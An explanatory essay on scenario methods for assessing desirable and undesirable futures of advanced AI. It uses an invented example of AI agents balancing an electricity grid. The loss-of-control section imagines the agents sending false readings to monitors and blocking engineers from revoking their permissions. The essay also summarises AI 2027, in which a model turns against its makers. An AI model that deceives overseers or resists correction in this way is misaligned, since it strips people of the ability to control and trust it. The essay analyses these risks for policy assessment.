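# Structured scenario methods for assessing desirable and undesirable futures of advanced AI

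## What technology assessment is, and what its scenarios are for

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's wider consequences, beyond whether it works and what it costs, to help people who have to make decisions about it. The assessor of a new airport, for example, looks at the noise over nearby houses as well as the number of flights. Since many of the consequences that matter have not happened yet, assessors often work with scenarios. A scenario is a consistent account of a possible future and how it comes about, without a claim that it will happen. Assessors of advanced AI can get scenarios from experts, officials or citizens by asking them, in ordered steps, which futures they want and which they fear, a process called elicitation.

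### From Congress to the European parliaments

The U.S. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*. Its stated reason was that new technologies were having ever larger effects, good and bad, while neither the federal agencies nor Congress's own staff could supply timely and independent information about them. Decker (2023), in *Emerging and enabling technologies*, a lecture on the field's motives, recalls that Congress also had a political reason, since it wanted more control over the executive and kept receiving studies that contradicted each other.

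The office's basic function was to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Its staff had to trace cause and effect where they could, compare technical methods, and compare programmes for reaching the same goal. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policy. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, but by then the idea had spread to Europe. According to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, bodies serving the British, French, German, Dutch, Danish and European parliaments founded a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), in 1990. EPTA explains that some parliaments do the work through a committee of their own members, some through a unit in their administration, and others through an independent institute. The network now has 23 members, and EPTA lists a German study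 of the potential and risks of AI agents among their new projects.

EPTA's members consult citizen panels and stakeholders as well as experts. Decker explains that they do so because a formally correct decision may still fail to win acceptance. His example is Gorleben, where Germany once planned to bury its high-level radioactive waste.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma that technology assessment has faced ever since. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they know the effects, factories, habits, laws and other technologies depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on the dilemma, explains that the effects are hard to know early because young technologies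 are still changing shape, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life. The same process that reveals a technology's effects also makes it hard to change.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a problem similar to Collingridge's, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on AI may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. AI arguably makes Collingridge's problem worse, because waiting is less certain to bring the knowledge he assumed it would. The report notes that tests before release often fail to predict how an AI system behaves in the real world, and that the technology changes quickly while evidence about its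 risks comes in slowly. Findings about one generation of systems may therefore arrive when people are already using the next.

At best, a scenario workshop gives an assessor a list of consequences to look out for and some idea of which early choices would be hard to undo. It cannot show how a technology will actually behave. The work also takes time, and Decker notes that thorough analysis conflicts with political deadlines. Assessors have to decide which facts are relevant enough to study, and that choice affects how uncertain their results are.

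### An illustration: AI agents on the electricity grid

In an invented example, a national grid operator, which must match electricity supply to demand at every moment, wants to hand this work to a group of AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act by themselves. The agents would forecast demand, buy reserve power, tell large batteries when to charge, and order factories to cut their consumption when power runs short. For two years they would only advise the control-room engineers. After that they would act on their own within fixed limits, which the operator would widen as its confidence grew. The engineers could overrule the agents or switch them off. Parliament has to approve the plan and has asked its technology assessment office what its consequences could be. Those with a stake include households, the engineers, the owners and workers of a steelworks that uses a great deal of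 power, and a rural district where the operator would otherwise build a new high-voltage line.

### Three questions that a scenario can answer

The question of what could come of a technology is ambiguous. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what their users want to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how someone can reach a chosen target. The paper divides each group in two, and FoAM's practitioners' guide, *scenario methods*, lists the resulting six types.

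Predictive scenarios concern what will probably happen. A forecast assumes that events follow their likely course. In the grid illustration, the assessor assumes that electricity demand keeps growing at its present rate and works out how many instructions the agents will issue each day in five years. A what-if scenario assumes a particular event, such as a windless week in January, and predicts what would follow.

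Explorative scenarios describe what could happen, whether or not it is likely. External ones vary factors the user cannot control, such as the price of gas or the abilities of the next AI models. Strategic ones vary the user's own decisions, such as whether the operator keeps a full night shift of engineers.

In a normative scenario, the assessor starts from a target, such as a grid that runs on renewable power with no long blackouts, and asks how to get there. A preserving scenario reaches the target by adjusting present arrangements, while a transforming scenario starts from the view that those arrangements stand in the way and have to change. Backcasting is a normative method in which people describe the desired future and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

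Not everyone would call all six types scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues include predictions if the forecaster tests how the result shifts under different assumptions, but they concede that early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would have objected. Agreeing on the word matters less than keeping the questions apart, because a reader who takes a "could" for a "will" misunderstands the scenario. This happens easily with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think it plausible that AI could escape human control with results as extreme as human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Explorative scenarios are useful here because people can examine how the events might unfold without first agreeing on how likely they are. But a government dividing a budget between several risks needs some idea of how likely each one is, and explorative scenarios don't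 provide that.

Building scenarios involves much the same work whichever question the user has. Börjeson and colleagues describe it as gathering ideas and data, combining the parts into wholes, and checking that the wholes are consistent. Workshops and Delphi surveys help with the gathering. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Techniques such as morphological analysis, which removes combinations of factors that do not fit together, help with checking consistency.

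### Desirable for whom, and by which values

If the agents in the grid illustration work well and power becomes cheaper and more reliable, people could agree on every fact about the grid and still disagree about whether that future is desirable. Households with lower bills may think it is, and so may the rural district if better balancing makes the new line unnecessary. Steelworkers may disagree if their shifts are cancelled at an hour's notice whenever the agents order the plant to cut consumption.

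Decker lists several such clashes, including those between people who live in a fine landscape and a state that wants to run a power line through it, and between people living now and the presumed interests of later generations. He separates these clashes of interest from conflicts of value, such as disagreement over whether nuclear power is a responsible choice at all. The difference matters in practice because the operator might compensate the steelworkers for lost shifts, but would have a harder time compensating someone who believes machines should never decide whose power goes off.

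acatech's *Technology Futures*, a position from Germany's academy of engineering, goes as far as to deny that objective technology futures exist: every one contains assumptions and value judgements. That sits badly with the 1972 Act, in which Congress asked for "competent, unbiased information". The two can be partly reconciled. Whether the agents respond faster than a human shift is a question of fact, and so is the price of a power line. The selection of futures to describe, and of effects to count as harm, is another matter, and there acatech asks authors to disclose the values, agendas and interests behind their work. Disclosure is a weaker standard than neutrality, but an assessor can actually meet it.

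Who describes the future also matters because expectations can fulfil themselves. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) points to a long line of research on how they do this by attracting investment and shaping regulation. If enough grid operators believe that agents will run every grid within ten years, they may stop training engineers, which would make that outcome more likely. Some scholars therefore study how people imagine a technology's future, and what meaning they give the technology by doing so, whether or not that future arrives. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) counts hermeneutic technology assessment among these approaches.

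Calling a future "desirable" or "undesirable" in this field therefore requires saying who wants to reach or avoid it, and by what values.

### Two entry points and four cells

An assessor also has to choose where to begin. They can start from what a technology can do and ask what follows for society (a technology-centred exercise), or start from people, institutions, values or social problems and ask what part the technology plays in them (a society-centred exercise).

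Decker describes two reports that approached the same technologies from opposite starting points. In 2003 an American report by Roco and Bainbridge started from the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, then considered what the merger might do for human abilities, health and national security. A European expert group responded in 2004 by starting with social and environmental goals in areas such as health, education and energy, then looking for research that might serve them. The American report also dealt with society and education, so the contrast is not perfect, but the starting point affected what each group looked for.

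Without a fixed structure to follow, technical researchers seem to prefer the first route. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a review of how researchers in human–computer interaction write about the future, found that many papers concentrated on technological factors and often stressed positive opportunities. Papers that discussed the future at length varied more. The review covers only one field, but if the habit extends at all beyond it, unstructured exercises will tend to produce pleasant futures that begin with a product. Crossing the two entry points with the two kinds of future gives four cells, so participants can see which combinations they have missed.

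| | Desirable futures | Undesirable futures |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-centred** | What could the technology do that someone would welcome? Grid illustration: faster balancing lets the country use more wind power. | What could the technology do that someone would want to prevent? Grid illustration: agents of the same design all make the same mistake at once. |
| **Society-centred** | How do people want to live, and what part could the technology play? Grid illustration: the rural district wants a secure supply and no new power line. | What do people fear, and could the technology make it more or less likely? Grid illustration: poorer households fear that in a shortage they will lose power first. |

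In the society-centred row, "no part at all" is a valid answer, because the rural district might get what it wants from better insulation or a local battery, without AI agents. People who begin with the agents are less likely to think of that possibility.

### Loss of control

Loss of control has a special place among the undesirable futures discussed in the debate about advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses almost the same definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control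 "with no clear path to regaining control".

Both definitions depend on recovery, so they exclude many cases. If the agents in the grid illustration cause a blackout, and engineers switch them off and restore power by hand the same evening, the country has had a serious failure but no loss of control. Criminals hijacking the agents would not count either, because someone would still control them, even though the operator would not. Neither definition specifies how costly recovery must be, so loss of control can come in degrees.

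Casper and colleagues use "loss of control" for both a passive form, in which people cede control to AI systems, and an active form, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals undermine the measures that keep them under control. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction but restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active form. They describe the passive form as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important societal functions, and discuss part of it under human autonomy. Anyone comparing claims about loss of control therefore has to check which form the writer means. Casper and colleagues also mention people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and a gradual shift in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

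In the active form of the grid illustration, the agents might send false readings to the monitoring system and block the engineers' attempts to withdraw the agents' permissions. According to Bengio and colleagues, such an outcome would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. They judge the environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, with energy grids among their examples, and by the AI's access and permissions. Parliament can set conditions on access and permissions before it approves the plan, although it cannot make the grid less critical.

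The passive form requires no misbehaviour. Over fifteen years, the operator cuts the night shift, the last engineers who have balanced the grid by hand retire, and the electricity market comes to depend on trades that only the agents can make in time. The off switch still works, but using it would black out the country for weeks. This is an extreme version of the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma. Each step probably looked desirable to someone because it saved money, and perhaps nobody ever decided to give up control. An assessor could easily miss this by starting from what the agents can do, and would have a better chance of seeing it by starting from the control room and asking who will still know how to run the grid.

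## Starting from the technology

In the grid illustration, Parliament's assessors could study the agents' design before the agents began balancing the grid. They could work out how fast the agents would react, what data they would depend on and which equipment they could switch. A technology-centred exercise uses this kind of knowledge to develop possible futures. The assessors might examine the science for properties that will matter later, trace the consequences of a change outwards, ask which capabilities would have to come before a feared event, or write a history of the next few years. With any of these methods, they risk treating the technology as the only thing that decides what happens.

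### Prospective technology assessment

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Towards a prospective technology assessment*, proposed that assessors should begin at the research stage, before there is a product to assess. They meant their approach to extend the older methods without replacing them. Schmidt later presented it as an answer to critics such as the philosopher Petra Gehring, who found technology assessment too tame because, in her view, assessors leave alone the system of science and business that keeps producing new problems.

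Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, sets out four "orientations" for this work. He calls them intertwined, so they are more like considerations to keep in view than steps to follow. The first is to assess research early, while scientists and funders are still choosing what to work on. Schmidt thinks "science assessment" or "knowledge assessment" might be a better name for this. The 2010 paper points out that science enters at every stage of innovation, so an assessor can take an early look whenever new research feeds in.

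The assessor next examines the technology's purposes and potentials. Nobody can yet describe the consequences concretely, but the assessor can ask what the researchers intend, separate what the technology could realistically do from what its promoters promise, and record what nobody knows. Schmidt believes that people can know more at this stage than they usually admit, because many new technologies build on older ones or combine them. Collingridge held that harmful effects become known only late. Liebert and Schmidt call this "only partly true", though they agree that prediction is impossible.

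The assessor also looks for alternative paths together with the people who can take them. Schmidt lists scientists, engineers, politicians, university leaders, academy administrators and programme managers, who make, fund or regulate technology. The list omits households and steelworkers, which is a gap if the aim is to find out which futures are desirable and for whom.

Finally, the assessor examines what Schmidt calls the technoscientific core, which is the principles by which the technology works and the experiments and devices that already exist. He demonstrates this on synthetic biology, in which researchers redesign organisms or build them from new genetic material. Some people define the field as engineering applied to biology, others as the making of living systems that do not exist in nature, and others as an extreme form of gene technology. Schmidt finds something plausible in each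 definition, but thinks they describe goals, objects and methods and miss the underlying principle. He finds from the field's own writings that this principle is self-organisation, as researchers want living material to assemble and regulate itself. He then derives the risks from that principle, without guessing which products will reach the market.

In the grid illustration, an assessor using this approach would start before the operator invited bids. The assessor would ask whether the operator wants cheaper power, more wind power or a smaller payroll, which of the developer's claims anyone has demonstrated, and whether software that only proposes actions would do nearly as well. The question about the core would be whether the agents follow written rules or behaviour learned from data, since an engineer can read a rule but has to test learned behaviour.

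### Jonas's fear and Bloch's hope

The orientations help an assessor decide what to examine. For judging the findings, Schmidt draws on two philosophers with very different temperaments. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people must act in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life, and that fear is a useful guide when they cannot know what their actions will cause. This responsibility is one-way, because future generations, embryos and animals can do nothing in return. Schmidt calls this the preservation principle.

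Schmidt takes an "unfolding" principle from Ernst Bloch, the neo-Marxist author of *The Principle of Hope*. The principle is to start from the deficiencies of the present and ask how people would like to live. Bloch hoped for an "alliance technology" that would serve people while working in harmony with nature. Schmidt adds a procedure from discourse ethics, the approach associated with Jürgen Habermas, under which people should debate the future they want with respect for each other's interests and without anyone using power over the others. They need not agree, since well-founded dissent can also inform a decision. Schmidt also wants decisions to remain reversible.

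The pairing is explicit and matches the two columns of undesirable and desirable futures. Schmidt calls the principles complementary and wants to balance them. He also allows for judging actions by their outcomes, but warns that people who weigh only benefits tend to seize a supposed opportunity whenever nobody has proved a risk.

Schmidt gives no rule for cases in which preservation and unfolding conflict. On the invented grid, Jonas's principle would favour keeping a full crew who can balance supply and demand by hand, while Bloch's would favour the rural district's wish for a secure supply without a new power line. Parliament could try to do both, but it would have to choose if the savings from a smaller crew were meant to pay for the agents. Schmidt's own case study leans heavily towards Jonas. He expresses hope mainly by asking whether parts of synthetic biology could serve sustainable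 development, but spends many pages on the risks of self-organisation. An assessor who imitated the case study would probably describe the feared futures in much more detail than the desired ones.

### Late-modern technology

Engineers have traditionally tried to keep instability out of their machines, so that a brake, for example, responds the same way every time the driver presses the pedal. Schmidt uses the term "late-modern technology" for systems that organise themselves and therefore depend on instability. Liebert and Schmidt (2018), in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic*, describe three features of self-organisation: something new emerges, the system develops by its own dynamics while its designers set only the starting and boundary conditions, and some details that affect the result remain inaccessible to the designers. Such a technology can appear to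 act by itself, choosing means and adapting to its surroundings.

The control problem follows from the claim that these systems must pass through unstable states to organise themselves into something new, and that tiny differences can grow into large ones in those states. The standard example is a butterfly whose wingbeats in South America contribute to a thunderstorm in the United States. Engineers cannot measure and control every such detail, so they lose some of their ability to predict, reproduce and test what the system does. Schmidt argues that minor design changes will not help, because the instability that limits control also produces the behaviour people want from the system. Liebert and Schmidt likewise write that people who seek the power of these systems should expect a loss of control.

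Jonas recognised part of this in the 1980s, when he wrote that a constructor working with dead material is the only one acting, but that an organism acts too. Schmidt thinks the same is true of anything that organises itself through instability, whether or not it is alive.

Schmidt's chapter names AI, machine learning, robotics and autonomous software agents among the fields in which self-organisation plays a constitutive part, and says that computer scientists are helping to widen the idea of technology to include instability. The 2018 article mentions robotics and autonomous software agents in a similar list, but neither work analyses an AI system. FreedomLab's *Today's class of uncontrollable technology* (2020) makes the connection more fully. It applies Schmidt's concept to machine learning because a system that learns from data and its environment can behave in ways its creators did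 not program.

The concept fits AI unevenly. A bacterium evolves after its release, whereas developers can freeze a trained model, copy it and run it thousands of times on the same test. This gives them some of the reproducibility that Schmidt says late-modern technology lacks. The concept fits better when a group of agents keep learning and react to each other and to a market, as the agents on the invented grid might. "Control" also has a weaker meaning here than in AI researchers' definitions of loss of control. Schmidt's term covers systems that people cannot fully predict or steer, including many that they could still switch off. If the grid agents were late-modern, Parliament would have reason to look for a control problem, but not yet evidence of a permanent one.

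Liebert and Schmidt's work on ambivalence may be more useful for the slow, passive form of loss of control. They describe an "ambivalence of success", in which a technology becomes a problem because so many people adopt it. A single car would do little harm, but mass car use caused road deaths and pollution and contributed to climate change. The invented grid's gradual dependence on its agents follows the same pattern. An assessor who starts from the technology can therefore identify this future, provided they ask what happens if the technology works and everyone buys it.

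Schmidt says that early assessment is feasible because people already know the predecessors of a new technology, but he later warns that self-organising systems may not resemble anything familiar. That would undermine the comparison with known cases on which risk assessment rests. Both claims can be true of different parts of the same system. Assessors of the grid agents could learn from existing control software how an operator hands over a task, but they would learn little from it about how a group of learning agents behaves in a shortage.

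Schmidt asks whether researchers could find a safer version of the same principle, such as cell-free biological systems with less capacity to organise themselves, and whether society should promote inherently unstable technology at all. For the grid, the choice would be between agents with tightly limited freedom and a conventional program that calculates the cheapest safe schedule.

### The futures wheel

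Prospective assessment identifies properties worth worrying about, but it gives little help in tracing their effects on daily life. The futures wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn devised in the early 1970s, is a simple way to trace them. Participants write a change in the middle of a sheet of paper and draw a ring of its direct, or first-order, consequences around it. They then ask what would follow from each of these, which gives a ring of second-order consequences, and repeat the question for the third order.

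On the invented grid, the change in the middle would be that agents replace engineers in balancing supply and demand. Three of the chains might run as follows.

| First-order consequence | Second-order consequence | Third-order consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents correct imbalances faster than a human shift could. | The operator relies on more wind power and pays fewer gas plants to stand by. | Some gas plants close, and fewer remain that could restart the grid after a blackout. |
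| Engineers have less to do at night. | The operator cuts the night shift and trains fewer recruits. | After some years hardly anyone can balance the grid by hand. |
| The agents order the steelworks to cut consumption at short notice. | The steelworks buys its own agents to predict these orders. | The two sets of agents react to each other in ways that nobody has tested. |

The exercise is useful because a welcome consequence can lead to unwelcome ones. Faster balancing is a benefit, but two steps later it leaves the country less able to recover from a blackout. Participants who stopped at the first ring would have recorded only the benefit. They might also have missed the untested interaction between the two sets of agents, because it depends on how the steelworks responds and not only on how the grid agents are designed.

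A futures wheel becomes speculative very quickly. If every entry leads to three others, three rings contain 39 consequences, and participants have no obvious way to tell which are important. Longer chains are also less likely to hold. If each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the one before it has held, a third-order consequence has only about a one in three chance of coming about by that route, although on paper it looks as likely as the others.

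The wheel also spreads outwards from one cause, so it has no natural place for a second cause or a feedback loop. The operator might be short of engineers anyway because many are retiring, and the loss of engineers would in turn make it depend more heavily on the agents. Participants can add arrows, but after a few they are drawing a causal map.

### Milestones and canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) use causal maps to work backwards from an event that would transform society to the advances in AI that would have to come first. They call the advances that open the way to many others "canaries", after the birds that miners once took underground to warn them of bad air.

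The method has three steps. Researchers first collect milestones from experts through interviews, workshops or surveys. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, then turning each limit into a milestone. They advise against asking what it would take to build a human-level AI, because no one has expertise in that. For broad questions about intelligence, they would also consult psychologists, philosophers and people who study animal cognition.

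The experts then draw a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, but the group can agree on a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. They may draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks, which are milestones without which later progress is impossible.

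One of the paper's two illustrations concerns voter manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what they still cannot do with current technology. They might answer that social-media bots converse so badly that voters notice them and leave. A workshop of language-processing experts, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the language skills that a better bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone offer sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes and feelings in text, as a possible canary. They conducted no interviews for this example and assumed that language was the bottleneck.

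The other illustration draws on more data. It concerns high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about what current methods lacked. She and her co-author turned the answers into milestones and drew the arrows themselves, so the graph shows their own hypotheses rather than a consensus among the experts. It gave three candidate canaries: representations that separate the elements of an input so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things it cannot observe directly, such as another person's intentions.

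An early warning is only useful if it leaves time to act, and Cremer and Whittlestone admit that the time may be short. In their voter example, a regulator who started monitoring bots when the paper came out would have had little more than a year before fluent chatbots became available to the public in late 2022. The bots' fluency also did not prove that manipulation would work, since the paper describes the effect of such campaigns on elections as contested. The canaries for machine intelligence have a different weakness. "Flexible memory" comes without a test, so two observers could disagree about whether the same AI system has passed that milestone today.

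Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that experts may draw the wrong arrows and send regulators to watch the wrong research, and that a good map of milestones might help developers reach them sooner. They add that the method does not determine which event to worry about. They still prefer a structured guess to the unstructured ones officials would otherwise rely on, and would rather have some false alarms than miss a major change. This seems reasonable if monitoring takes little effort, but less convincing if each alarm leads to burdensome restrictions.

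They mainly want canaries to help the public decide when to debate a technology. In the grid illustration, the experts might find that several milestones depend on an agent's ability to recognise when its sensor readings are wrong. Parliament could include a test for this ability in its approval and hold a public hearing when an agent passes. Citizens would then discuss unsupervised control shortly before it became feasible, while the engineers were still in the control room.

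### AI 2027

Causal graphs show what depends on what but leave out dates and people, which narrative scenarios include. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would come next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They extrapolated trends in computing power and AI performance, and drew on comments from experts and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies.

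The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027, after evidence emerges that the company's newest model is working against its makers. In one ending the company races on, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other it slows down and switches to models that people can monitor more easily. Humans keep control, although a small group holds most of it. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown was added to offer a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

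The scenario is detailed enough to check against events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Slowing the whole scenario to that pace would move the fork from autumn 2027 to about the beginning of 2029. This is a crude estimate, because the scenario depends on AI research getting faster as AI takes over more of it.

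The grading of AI 2027 was a self-assessment and could cover only the scenario's opening months. Those months consist largely of extrapolated trends, so their score is little evidence about whether AI systems would turn against their makers or how a company would respond. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail gives it another way to be wrong. The year in the title makes it easy to forget that 2027 was not offered as a firm date and that the forecasters' median estimates for the arrival of very powerful AI were later.

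### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own momentum and society has to adapt to the results. Anyone who starts from a technology risks being accused of holding this view. If the accusation were fair, it would be serious, because there would be little point in assessing a technology that nobody could influence.

Schmidt rejects determinism outright and says that technology assessment exists to counter it. The 2010 paper warns that assessors might slip back into determinism if they take Collingridge's dilemma to mean that control always comes too late, because they would then have accepted that society cannot shape technology. Schmidt's phrase about systems with "a life of their own," which does sound deterministic, describes how such systems behave once people have built them. He leaves open whether people should build them.

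Cremer and Whittlestone also reject talk of inevitable impacts: "We are not mere bystanders in this AI revolution." Their graphs do not show this very well, because the milestones are capabilities and the arrows run only between them. A reader sees a route towards machine intelligence with no point where a company abandons the work or a parliament forbids it. *AI 2027* does contain a decision that determines the ending, but it comes after two and a half years in which events mostly follow the trends, which may leave the impression that no earlier decision mattered. The charge therefore has some force against the way these methods present the future, even where the people who wrote them hold no such view.

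A better account has to allow for choices that later become unavailable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a social change "practically irreversible" if no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They give electricity as an example, since removing it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Yet they argue that whether mass surveillance permanently changes the power of authoritarian states to suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology, since a government with enough money can already carry it out.

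Some futures are impossible whatever society wants, and this is a good reply to the charge against starting from the technology. Liebert and Schmidt reject the idea that science is only a social process, and insist on the "resistance" of material objects. Their 2018 article gives the example of uranium enrichment, which can supply both fuel for reactors and material for weapons. Governments can restrict who enriches uranium, but they cannot change the physics that makes the weapons use possible.

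The grid also has limits of this kind. However clever the agents are, they cannot send more current through a line than it can carry without overheating. Nor can they get a wind-powered country through a windless week without stored energy, imports, other power stations or lower consumption. An assessor can rule out any scenario that assumes otherwise, with more confidence than most forecasts allow.

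The reply works only for permanent limits, and people often mistake a present shortcoming for one. A claim that AI systems cannot do something may describe a law of nature or only current models. Cremer and Whittlestone treat the limits their experts named as milestones, meaning they expect researchers to overcome at least some of them. An assessor who treated the same limits as fixed would rule out the futures that the canaries are meant to warn of.

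Even a correct limit allows many different futures. In the windless week, consumption must match what the country can supply, but this physical limit does not determine whether the steelworks closes, every household loses power for two hours a day, or the poorest districts go dark first. This is why some researchers pair their scenarios of AI with separate scenarios of the society that will use it.

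## Starting from society

For the invented grid, an assessor who starts from society would first find out who staffs the control room, how the country decides who loses power in a shortage, and whether the rural district trusts the operator. The answers describe the country today, but the agents may run the grid for decades, so the assessor also needs accounts of what the country could become.

### A society for each AI scenario

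Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, argue that nobody can understand the effects of AI from the technology alone. They support this with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the British War Office turned it down. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, in the last weeks of World War II.

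Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if several countries had been able to build the atomic bomb in the early 1930s. The physics would have been the same, but the bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, as extremist movements grew and Japan pursued an empire in Asia. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know whether governments would have used it in regional wars or whether fear of it would have prevented a larger war.

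The thought experiment is a good reason to study context, but it shows little about how a particular context would change the outcome. It also moves the bomb to another decade while leaving that decade much as it was, even though the war was the reason the United States spent so heavily on the bomb. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recognise that the war sped up the work. An assessor therefore can't freely combine any technology with any society.

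Under one proposal, assessors write two sets of scenarios, one about how AI might develop and one about the context, which may be anything from the whole world to a small group of people. They can write the context scenarios by any method that produces a varied set. They then "inject" the AI scenarios into the contexts and ask what would happen in each.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen apply this approach to universities, using the example of an AI tool that sorts research into clusters and suggests links between distant fields. The tool speeds up collaboration in a university that already encourages work across departments, but in one that keeps its departments apart, few people use it and little changes. Even in the first university, the tool doesn't resolve how funding is divided.

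The same AI scenario can also look like growth to a technologist and collapse to someone who studies the labour market. Virmajoki and Laakkonen write that "nothing is a collapse in itself," because an event is a collapse only from the point of view of people in some context. This is another reason to ask for whom a future is desirable.

Injecting AI into a social scenario works best over a few years or in a single organisation, where the assessor can describe the context without saying much about AI. Over fifteen years or more, AI would help shape the society into which the assessor injects it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen agree that AI and society may evolve together, but give no procedure for this. The assessor could revise the social scenario after each injection and then inject AI again.

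In the invented grid example, the assessor could place identical agents in two countries. The first still trains engineers and has a law that sets which customers lose power last. The second can't recruit engineers and lets the operator decide the order of power cuts. Within a few years, the second country might be unable to do without the agents, although they have the same abilities in both.

### Clarke's framework

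Clarke (2025), in *Technological Impact Assessment*, gives a more detailed list of what an assessor should find out about a society. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic, believes that government technology assessment has narrowed over fifty years and now concentrates on economic benefits, with little public involvement. His view of public involvement seems inconsistent with the citizen panels that Europe's parliamentary offices consult, although much of his criticism concerns the U.S. Government Accountability Office and the OECD. His framework lists twelve elements for a team to consider when planning an assessment.

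| Group | Elements | What the assessors would settle for the grid illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Purpose; technology | What does Parliament need to know, and by when? Which properties of the agents could help or harm people? |
| Factors | Stakeholders; interaction of people and technology; political power; possible trajectories; domains of application; culture | Whom do the agents affect, who can influence the decision, and where else might the operator use the agents? |
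| Features | Deliverables; way of working; research techniques; policy analysis | Will citizens take part or only comment on a draft? Will the assessors recommend a policy? |

The technology comes second in this list, before the stakeholders, so the framework is not entirely society-centred. But four of the six factors concern people and institutions, and Clarke wants assessors to return to earlier elements as they learn more.

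Clarke pays particular attention to "usees", people who are affected by a system but take no part in it. He writes that organisations often overlook them because sponsors tend to consider only those with enough power to make a project fail. In the control room, the engineers are users of the agents. Usees include a patient on a ventilator at home and a neighbour who would barely notice a ten-minute power cut. If the assessor grouped both under "households", the assessment would miss the difference between them.

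When a group is too large to consult directly, Clarke suggests consulting organisations that represent it, such as consumer associations and civil liberties councils. This is practical, but an association's members may differ from the people it represents. For example, a consumer group whose members mostly worry about bills might not think of the patient.

The framework also distinguishes features, which designers build into a system to give it particular capabilities, from affordances, which are uses that people discover or contrive for themselves, sometimes against the designers' intentions. Suppose one feature of the grid system lets its agents order a factory to cut its consumption, and the operator pays for each unit saved. A factory manager might notice that running every machine just before an expected order makes the cut look larger and earns a bigger payment. The agents' forecasts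 of household demand could also show a burglar, or the police, when a house is empty. A factory manager or a police officer might quickly think of these uses, which an engineer who studied only the design might miss.

Clarke gives smart grids as an example of a technology that is "hidden from view" and offends few people, unlike driverless cars. This makes the work harder for the assessors in the illustration, because people asked for their views on balancing agents may have none. They would probably say more about their last power cut, or about who in their street would be in danger during a long one.

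The framework is a planning aid, and Clarke says it still needs evaluation across different technologies and settings. He shows how it would work in a small case, a suburban trial of delivery drones. He leaves the choice of research techniques to each project, but warns that surveys and focus groups are of limited use for emerging technologies because there is little reliable information about these technologies.

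### Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning

One way to deal with the lack of information is to brief people and then have them write a story. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) call their version scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning, where "sociotechnical" means looking at people and technology together. They developed it because most assessments of AI's impact rely on companies and experts, who favour risks they already know and can measure.

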